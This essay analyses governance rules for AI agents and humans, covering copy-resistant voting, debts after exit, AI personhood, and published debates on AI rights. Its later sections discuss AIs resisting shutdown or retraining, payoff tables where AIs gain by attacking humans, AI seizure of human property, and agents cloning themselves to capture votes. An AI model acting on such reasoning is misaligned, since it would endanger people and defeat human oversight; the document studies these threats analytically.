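Many systems compromise by requiring more than a simple majority. The blockchain Cardano, for example, requires 67% approval from the representatives who vote on behalf of its users. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) proposes simulations to test what would happen if the threshold rose to 75% or participation fell to 15%. The higher threshold would reduce the share needed to block a proposal from about a third to about a quarter.

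A protocol could also set different thresholds for different decisions. A majority could decide when to repair the road, a larger majority could change the voting procedure, and nobody could take away a party's hall without that party's consent. Existing commitments could stay under the rules that applied when the parties made them.

Researchers have begun to let AI agents amend rules directly. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents harvest a shared resource and can propose new laws as short programs. Before each vote, the software runs the proposal on a copy of the current situation and reports the effects. If a majority approves, the law runs every round.

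This trial run would help Archivist and Builder notice an unintended effect before they voted. Some of the other checks offer weaker protection. The software requires changes to the agents' accounts and the common treasury to add up to zero, so a law cannot create money. But a law that moved all of one agent's money to the majority would pass that check. The software rejects harvest limits that would force agents into poverty, but it allows laws that change the membership, so voters might also remove an opponent.

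### Votes for agents that can copy themselves

If every agent has one vote, Builder can start nine copies of itself and outvote Archivist by ten to one. Even if the protocol required 90% approval, Builder would have enough votes.

Votes could depend on deposits instead. If each hour of power deposited brings one vote, copying gains Builder nothing, because 100 hours divided among four copies still bring 100 votes. But the wealthiest party may then decide everything. Some voting schemes limit this by giving each voter the square root of its deposit in votes, but this rewards copying again. Builder gets 10 votes for depositing 100 hours alone, while four copies depositing 25 hours each get 5 votes apiece, or 20 in total. In general, dividing a deposit equally among n copies multiplies its votes by √n.

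The protocol could also count owners rather than agents. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, treats a person, their lasting records and all the agents acting for them as a single party. If each party had one vote, copying an agent would bring no extra votes. Liu admits that nothing prevents someone from running several parties under different names, but expects the need for a good reputation to discourage this, since each new party starts without one.

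That incentive works better for trade than for voting. An owner who wants to win a single vote may not care that its new parties have no reputation. The protocol could therefore require parties to be members for some time before they can vote, and bar anyone who joined after a proposal appeared from voting on it. An owner who planned far enough ahead could still get around both rules.

### Leaving with debts

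A party that loses a vote may want to leave. Suppose Builder owes Archivist 25 hours of power by day 20 and announces on day 12 that it is leaving. A good rule would let Builder leave at once but withhold its deposit until its debts were settled. Making Builder settle its debts first would let Archivist trap it by disputing every payment, and cancelling the debts would give others little reason to offer Builder credit.

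*AGNT2* (2026), a design for a blockchain where agents hire each other, has a rule of this kind. An agent that deregisters gets its deposit back only after a waiting period. A 30-day wait would be long enough to claim Builder's debt from the deposit, but too short if Archivist discovers a year later that a scan was secretly copied. The deposit may also be too small. If Builder has deposited 40 hours and owes 100, its creditors could lose 60, so they need to see its total debts before they extend more credit.

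The old rules must also still apply to the old debts. Otherwise, the remaining members could wait for Builder to lose its vote and then triple what it owes.

### Two drafts from 2026

AgentCity and the Common Respect Protocol answer these questions very differently. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents with different owners write rules, software carries them out and humans judge disputes. Ruan and Zhang both work at the NetX Foundation, which has a stake in the idea. Ruan's earlier paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), proposed an economy of agents that runs on the foundation's blockchain and uses its own token.

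Christopher Cook, a political writer who wants all government to be voluntary, wrote the Common Respect Protocol for human communities with different systems of government. In *Building a Just World, Part 4*, Cook (2026) counts taxation as a trespass alongside theft and rules out any controlling authority or constitution for the protocol. The protocol's first draft, published in *Building a Just World, Part 7*, has nine short articles.

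| Question | AgentCity | Common Respect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Humans write the constitution and procedures. Agents write the contracts for particular tasks | Cook wrote the draft, and signatories accept it voluntarily |
| Who can change them? | A human panel can amend the constitution. Agents vote on task contracts | No article covers amendments |
| How do votes work? | Each agent has one vote, and 60% must take part | No article provides for voting |
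| Who judges a breach? | Software raises alarms, and a panel of at least five humans rules on them | An arbitrator the parties agree on |
| What happens to debts after exit? | Deposits for a task stay locked until the system has verified the work | Debts may persist but cannot delay exit |

AgentCity's voters rank all the proposals and select the one that wins the most head-to-head comparisons. At least 60% of agents must vote, but the winner does not need 60% approval. If 120 of 200 agents vote on two proposals, one can win with 61 votes, less than a third of the membership. Software then checks the winner against the constitution, including its budget limits.

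Every agent must put down a deposit to register, so creating copies costs money. The system also checks for groups whose rankings are suspiciously similar, and delays a proposal if such a group holds a critical share of the votes. This might catch ten copies of Builder, but it might also flag honest agents that agree because they run on the same model. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that small groups, or groups that cooperate only on important votes, could escape detection. They also accept Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's result that, with three or more possible winners, any voting rule that involves no chance and no dictator sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. AgentCity therefore aims only to make manipulation cost more than it gains.

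Humans keep control of the most important questions. Their panel can freeze agents, penalise owners and amend the constitution. Its members can't judge cases involving their own agents, and a member can lose their deposit by a two-thirds vote. But the system depends on special agents that run debates and turn decisions into code, and Ruan and Zhang assume that those agents are honest. If the panel is corrupt and most of the voting agents are hostile, the design has no further defence.

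Ruan and Zhang reported no results from their main experiments, which were still running when they published. They planned to compare four levels of governance, from none to the complete system, with ten runs of 200 agents at each level. Halfway through, they would add 15 hostile agents, five of them voting as a bloc, and remove 20 agents with good reputations. They predicted that more than half of the agents would take part in making rules, and said that participation below 20% would indicate that a few agents had captured the process. A pilot with five agents showed only that the experiment was feasible.

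Even good results would leave much of the constitution untested, because a program with fixed rules stands in for the human judges and the agents cannot change the procedures they vote under. With the default settings, the system would also pay out $98,700 a month but take in only about $51,000, so humans would have to adjust the fees or payments.

Cook's draft leaves far more to later agreements. Its articles ban starting violence, interfering with property, blocking common travel routes and punishing people by association. The property article doesn't define ownership, and Cook leaves pollution and digital property to be dealt with separately. He also left the word "proportional" out of the article on defensive force to keep the text simple. The draft would therefore not settle who owns the site's north wall or how hard Archivist could push Builder away from it.

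The ninth article forbids signatories to interfere in each other's internal affairs. It resembles Nozick's answer to Sen, because it keeps such matters out of collective choice even if outsiders care a lot about them. If Archivist signed, it could save Builder's record halls only by trading for them. The article could conflict with the fifth, which guarantees everyone the right to leave a community. The draft doesn't make clear when other signatories could intervene if a community stopped its members from leaving. One reader asked Cook for practical solutions to this case.

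Cook points to the Hanseatic League and medieval Ireland as imperfect precedents, but neither used these articles, so they are weak evidence that the articles would work. Another reader objected that powerful people would capture any system of justice. The draft is also vulnerable to someone who refuses to cooperate. Cook leaves debts that remain after exit to arbitration, and signatories can choose an arbitrator in advance or after a dispute begins. If Builder left before agreeing on an arbitrator, it could reject every name Archivist suggested and never provide the 25 hours it owed.

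## Who is included, and whether the strong would keep faith with the weak

If Builder leaves the protocol owing 25 hours of power, Archivist knows which agent owes the debt. That would be less clear if Builder had first copied itself, merged with another agent, or acquired new goals through retraining. A protocol therefore needs rules for deciding who is a party. Its weaker parties also need some reason to expect that the stronger ones will keep treating them as parties after it becomes safe to stop.

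### What makes something a party

A full party must meet four conditions. It must be able to hold assets, because otherwise it could never compensate anyone. It must understand the terms it agrees to. It must be answerable for a breach, meaning others can take away something it would rather keep. And others must be able to identify it over time, so they can find it when a debt falls due. It doesn't have to be conscious, and something that meets only some of these conditions can still have some rights or duties.

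*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community assigns to solve practical problems, and that it can divide up. An AI might be able to make contracts and pay damages, for example, without having a vote. The bundle also needs an address, meaning a stable way to find its holder and hold it responsible.

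The law already recognises partial persons of this kind. A ship mainly has responsibilities under maritime law: a court can arrest one that has caused damage, and sell it to pay the claim if the owner doesn't appear. The Whanganui River mainly has rights. New Zealand made it a legal person in 2017, partly to recognise the local Māori view of it as an ancestor.

| Candidate | What it lacks | Possible status |
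|---|---|---|
| A human owner who has not visited for years | Only speed | Full party, with an agent that may act for it within set limits |
| A repair robot with no goals of its own | Understanding, and anything to lose | Property, with an owner who answers for damage |
| A program that outlived its owner and buys its own power | Anyone else who would pay for its mistakes | Party, if it keeps enough in deposit |
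| Bats that roost in a record hall | Assets, understanding and responsibility | Holder of claims that a guardian enforces |

The example of the program that outlived its owner comes from Leibo and colleagues. A protocol could require every AI to have a human sponsor, but they expect sponsors to die, hide behind shell companies, or argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the AI did. They suggest adapting the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to do business with, which also capped the owner's liability. A protocol could similarly require an AI to keep registered capital or insurance. The cap is a weakness, because the AI could cause more damage than the fund can cover.

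The bats are harder to include. They can't offer the parties anything or threaten them, so a protocol based purely on bargaining will protect them only if some party cares about bats. Archivist might make concessions to protect them if it counted them as part of the record. If nobody cared, the argument for protecting them would have to be moral, and neither agent's utility function gives weight to moral arguments.

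### Copies, mergers and retraining

Suppose Builder owns 40 hours of power and owes Archivist 25. It copies itself, gives the copy all 40 hours, and announces that it can't settle the debt. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens under a new name.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as one actor. This helps predict what they will do, but whoever keeps the register can't observe their goals, and copies that start out the same may become different. It is safer to base the register on the copies' history. If Builder split into two copies, both would be liable for the whole of its earlier debt to Archivist, though Archivist could collect it only once. If Archivist owed Builder 10 hours before the split, the two copies would have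 to share those 10 hours.

The same rule should cover anything the protocol gives to each party. If the protocol reserved some power for every newcomer, Builder could use up the reserve by copying itself, just as it could win votes that way. Salib and Goldstein note that replicating an AI is as easy as copying and pasting, citing the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's work on digital minds. AIs could therefore soon outnumber people many times over, and Salib and Goldstein would not give them a right to replicate without oversight.

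A merger can hurt creditors who had no say in it. Suppose Archivist has 100 hours and owes 80, while Surveyor has 20 and owes 100. If they merge, the new agent has 120 hours and owes 180, so it can cover two-thirds of each debt. Archivist's creditors would have received all 80 hours without the merger, but now they get about 53. A protocol could let creditors demand the hours they are owed, or security for them, before a merger takes effect. The merged agent would then inherit both agents' duties.

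Retraining raises the opposite problem, because the agent keeps its name but may no longer behave the same way. If Builder's owner retrains it to plant gardens, its debts should survive, or any owner could cancel a debt by retraining the debtor. Its good reputation should not carry over automatically, since other agents came to trust Builder by watching how the old version behaved. Under one technical test that Leibo and colleagues describe, an agent is new if it starts from default settings, carries over no stored state and has its own cryptographic keys. A retrained Builder with its old memory would fail that test, so it would remain the same party. If the owner can retrain it at will, though, the owner should guarantee its promises.

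### Why each side might attack first

These rules assume that the other parties can make Builder comply. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider what happens between humans and AIs that humans can no longer reliably control. These AIs have goals at least somewhat different from their owners', and are strong enough to have a chance in a fight but not so strong that they would lose nothing by fighting.

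Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would do better with one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to switch off or retrain the first. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist. Each side then has to decide whether to attack, which means disabling the other permanently. In the table, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans leave AIs alone | Humans attack |
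|---|---|---|
| AIs leave humans alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| AIs attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

These are the payoffs of the raiding game multiplied by a thousand, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Repetition helped Archivist and Builder because the victim of a raid could retaliate the next day, but here a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate. Threatening the AIs with legal penalties wouldn't help either, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

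Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration and accept that the real situation might be a different game. The problem would be easier to solve if, for example, each side preferred peace whenever it expected peace from the other.

### Why protection from harm might not be enough

Humans could forbid anyone to delete AIs or change their goals, but still make them work almost entirely for human ends. Salib and Goldstein model this by changing what each side gets when humans press their advantage and the AIs don't resist. The AIs get 1,500 instead of 0, and the humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000.

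This does produce peace. If humans exploit AIs, the AIs get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so they obey. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting obedient AIs and 3,000 by leaving them alone, so they exploit. But the peace depends on the exploitation, because if humans left the AIs alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by holding back.

The result also depends on the exact payoffs. The AIs must receive more than 1,000 to obey, and the humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that if the original prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no level of protection would work, although both sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

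Their other objection is that AIs would have little reason to believe the promise. Each extra protection requires humans to give something up, so humans could gain by withdrawing it later. If AIs were becoming more powerful, humans might also want to attack while they could still win.

Treating humanity as a single player makes this objection look stronger than it is. If a company profited from deleting an AI, other people would get none of the profit but would share the danger if AIs fought back, so they would have a reason to enforce the ban.

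### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three kinds of rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue those who harm them. Contracts matter most. A court can enforce a small exchange, such as computing power for a new vaccine, but a contract not to attack would be useless, since the winner could destroy the court.

In their model, each exchange gives each side 3 points, and both can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has 5,001 points, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. The other two rights protect these gains. Without property rights, anyone could confiscate what an AI earned, and without a right to sue, humans could back up their offers with threats to damage the AI.

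The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but if discounting is steep enough, no number of exchanges is sufficient. With a discount factor of δ per exchange, endless trade is worth 3/(1−δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trade is never worth more than 3,000. The result therefore depends on how quickly the two sides trade. If both had a daily discount factor of 0.9, like Archivist and Builder, they would need about 167 exchanges a day. Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to allow billions of agreements, so that may be easy to reach. But the model also fixes the gain from attacking at 5,000, and in practice trade would make both sides richer, which would increase that gain.

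Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing. If peaceful trade is worth V to each side, it makes sense for a side to hold back only if the chance that the other will too is at least 1,000/(V − 4,000). That threshold is 99.9% when V is 5,001, 50% when V is 6,000, and 10% when V is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein expect V to be very large. They add that a public grant of rights could become a focal point by showing that humans intend to trade.

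### What humans would have to sell

AIs would at first want to buy things that humans own, such as computers. Once they had bought what they wanted, trade could continue only if human work was still useful. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep it useful even if AIs did every task better. Suppose an AI can maintain its servers in one hour, and a person would need ten. If the AI could instead spend that hour designing machines and earn 100 hours of power, it would gain by paying the person 50 of those hours of power to do the maintenance.

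This works only while the AI's own time is scarce. If it could start a copy of itself to do the maintenance using 5 hours of power, it would pay the person no more than that, which might not be enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could end if AIs had no better use for their time, or if humans and AIs needed the same scarce energy.

They also point out that war destroys things both sides want. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than that. But if the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% and the humans 8%. Both would still do better with a peaceful division, but it could leave humans with anything from 8% to 28%. The destruction a war would cause can therefore prevent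 the war without protecting what humans own.

Rights might make matters worse by helping a moderately powerful AI become powerful enough that it no longer needs peace. Salib and Goldstein would limit this risk by denying AIs a general right to privacy or self-improvement, and by making them report how they use computing power. They would also base penalties on how much a breach helped an AI escape control, since the breach might not have done any harm yet.

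There is evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but in both cases neither side could easily eliminate the other.

### Assadi's argument from precedent

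Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that humans could be safe even if their work were worthless. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He suggests that humans might live entirely on income from land and shares, and that AIs would leave this property alone because taking it would make every AI wonder whether its own would be taken next. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Robin Hanson had made a similar point about exterminating any small group.

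Suppose Builder owns property worth 100 hours of power, and would gain 10 more by joining other AIs in seizing everything humans own. If the seizure raised Builder's chance of losing everything later by more than 10 percentage points, Builder would do better to refuse. Other agents might also stop investing, which would leave Builder with less to buy. But if Builder owned nothing, it would have nothing to lose from a collapse of property rights. This is one reason Assadi wants AIs to own property.

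In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 podcast interview, Daniel Filan pressed Assadi on why the seizures would spread, since AIs could take from everyone who does no useful work and then stop. Assadi answered that most AIs can expect newer models to make them obsolete, after which they too would live on their savings. The very best AIs might not fear this, but they would employ other AIs that did, and those AIs might refuse to work or demand more pay.

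Filan replied that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the victims might destroy the computers first. He also expected the economy to keep needing small, cheap models for simple tasks, so the winners would soon have to build replacements.

He names three conditions for the argument to work.

- No single AI is stronger than everyone else combined. An AI that could do everything itself would have no need for other agents' trust.
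- AIs can't coordinate perfectly. If they could act as one agent, they would not need property rights among themselves. Assadi expects them to go on having secrets and trouble binding their future selves.
- AIs join human society gradually, so that they depend on its property system before they could do without it.

For the first condition, Assadi considered whether AI could rapidly improve its own software. This depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if that number is above one and fades if it is below one. Assadi thought there was about an even chance that it had been above one in recent history, but that a shortage of chips and data would slow a sudden takeoff. He put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 5–10%. He made that estimate at the start of 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since.

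He put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction at roughly 5–10% even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute the inference that an AI that steals from humans would also steal from other AIs. People who see a farmer take eggs from his own hens don't conclude that he is a thief. AIs could likewise respect one another's property but not ours, and see no inconsistency. If so, seizing the 10 hours would add almost nothing to Builder's risk, and Builder would take them.

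Assadi, drawing on Grace's discussion of ants, answered that humans can understand an offer, whereas animals can't. A person who sells ice cream on a beach doesn't understand how Amazon runs its business, but Amazon doesn't take the ice cream. Filan pointed out that pigs seem to understand wanting not to be killed, and people kill them anyway. People don't spare pigs to set a good example for future AIs, either. Assadi said that pigs don't follow the rule and most people have never thought about the precedent, whereas AIs would know that stronger AIs were coming.

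The ability to understand an offer shows that AIs could include humans, but not that the AIs would want to. Amazon and the ice cream seller are also subject to a government stronger than either. The dispute resembles the one over whether Critch's norm against theft covers outsiders, since both depend on who counts as part of the group.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may have better ways to trust each other than property rights. They might inspect each other's minds, build a joint successor to represent them all, or merge. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell an honest successor design from one that cheated them.

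Inspection would only partly replace a general rule. An older AI needs to know how its much stronger successors will treat it, and it can't inspect minds that don't exist yet. A joint successor would solve that problem if every AI could check the design. But Assadi notes that one side could hide a back door in it that less sophisticated parties might not be able to find. Weaker AIs would then have the same reason as humans to prefer simple rules that they can check. If all the AIs were about equally skilled, this support for Assadi's argument would disappear.

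Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. They predict that the humans there would soon hold nearly all the power. The example is a stronger objection to humans ruling AIs than to humans keeping some savings. Assadi expects AIs to earn and invest until they own most property anyway, so there would be less left to take from humans, but humans would also have less to defend themselves with.

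### What the history supports

Both sides rely on past encounters between unequal groups. Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans did not respect the property of dodos and, until fairly recently, often did not respect that of people from other cultures. Assadi replies that even conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He says that including the Aztec royals made the country easier to run. That suggests the Spanish spared people who were useful to them, so the example gives no reason to expect that humans with nothing useful to offer would be spared.

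Assadi's main example of the damage that seizures do is Soviet "War Communism" between 1918 and 1921, when the government nationalised industry and took grain from peasants. He says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But a civil war was going on at the same time. The government was also taking property from people whose work it needed, so the case provides little evidence about the effects of taking from owners who produce nothing.

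Salib and Goldstein give a better example of fear spreading beyond the victims. They quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover a loan after the Inquisition had jailed the borrower. This supports the view that seizures also harm people who are not their targets, but the Inquisition continued them anyway.

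The treatment of the Cherokees is also a problem for Assadi. As he tells it, they adopted modern farming and a government modelled on that of the United States, and made treaties with it. President Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway. Assadi calls this irrational, since it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. Even if he is right, the harm from setting a bad precedent did not deter the stronger side. Even rare failures of deterrence may be a problem. Filan suggested assuming that each AI has a 0.5% chance of starting a seizure. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 63%. Assadi answered that the other AIs could police this, but the United States failed to do so when settlers invaded Cherokee land.

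Assadi accepts that the colonisation of Tasmania is the closest example of a total seizure that benefited the colonisers. Settlers killed many of the Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century and removed most of the survivors to a penal colony. He points to the enormous difference in technology, and to the absence of any shared property system or Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The example therefore supports his condition about gradual integration. The two sides disagree about whether AIs will meet that condition.

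### Whether law depends on human traits

All these cases involve humans on both sides, or at least on the stronger one. Katja Grace asked whether what keeps law stable among people would also work among agents that don't care about each other. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being attacked. Two of the things that support this commitment didn't seem to depend on human feelings. Anyone who tries to organise a breakaway majority risks punishment if the plan is discovered, and anyone who joins one has to worry about being the next target.

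Among humans, compassion and conformity might also help protect the weak. To separate their effects from those of law, Grace looked at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought these groups were often treated terribly, but still much better than they would be without law. She had not studied this in detail, and the comparison doesn't remove compassion completely, because even hated people usually have some friends and relatives who care about them.

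Grace's most useful point for a protocol is that an obvious division between two groups makes it easier for the stronger to rob the weaker. Each member of the stronger group can expect the rest to take its side, without any plotting that others could punish. Everyone can also see where the robbery will stop, so fewer of them fear being next. She therefore favoured a wide mixture of humans, AIs and combinations of the two, and warned against giving AIs and humans separate legal systems.

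Salib and Goldstein's limits on AI rights would draw a line between humans and AIs, since humans would have rights to privacy and reproduction that AIs lacked. A protocol could reduce the problem by basing limits on abilities instead. It might restrict copying for any party that can copy itself within a day, and require reports from any party that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. Most of the parties affected would still be AIs, but a small AI might then face rules closer to a human's than to a large AI's.

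### Where the sides disagree about the facts

The three arguments rest on different predictions.

| Question | Salib and Goldstein | Assadi | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will one AI overpower everyone else? | Possibly, and rights would not help then | Unlikely | Plausible, and hard to call |
| Will AIs have a use for human work? | Perhaps long after they surpass us | His argument doesn't need it | No |
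| Can AIs trust each other without a general respect for property? | Their argument doesn't depend on it | Only partly | Probably |
| Would robbing humans make AIs fear each other? | Their argument doesn't depend on it | Yes | No |

Salib and Goldstein's argument could therefore work with a single AI, provided that AI still gained from trade and could lose from a fight. Assadi's argument needs many AIs, but it would still hold if human work ended.

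Researchers could begin to test the last question now. They could put AI agents of several strengths in a simulated market, let the strongest seize the savings of agents that no longer work, and measure whether the others save less or refuse to trade. In half the runs, the victims could carry a label that no other agent has. If the others kept saving and trading as before in those runs, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. But today's agents may have learned caution about theft from human writing, so a result in Assadi's favour would be weaker evidence about agents trained in other ways.
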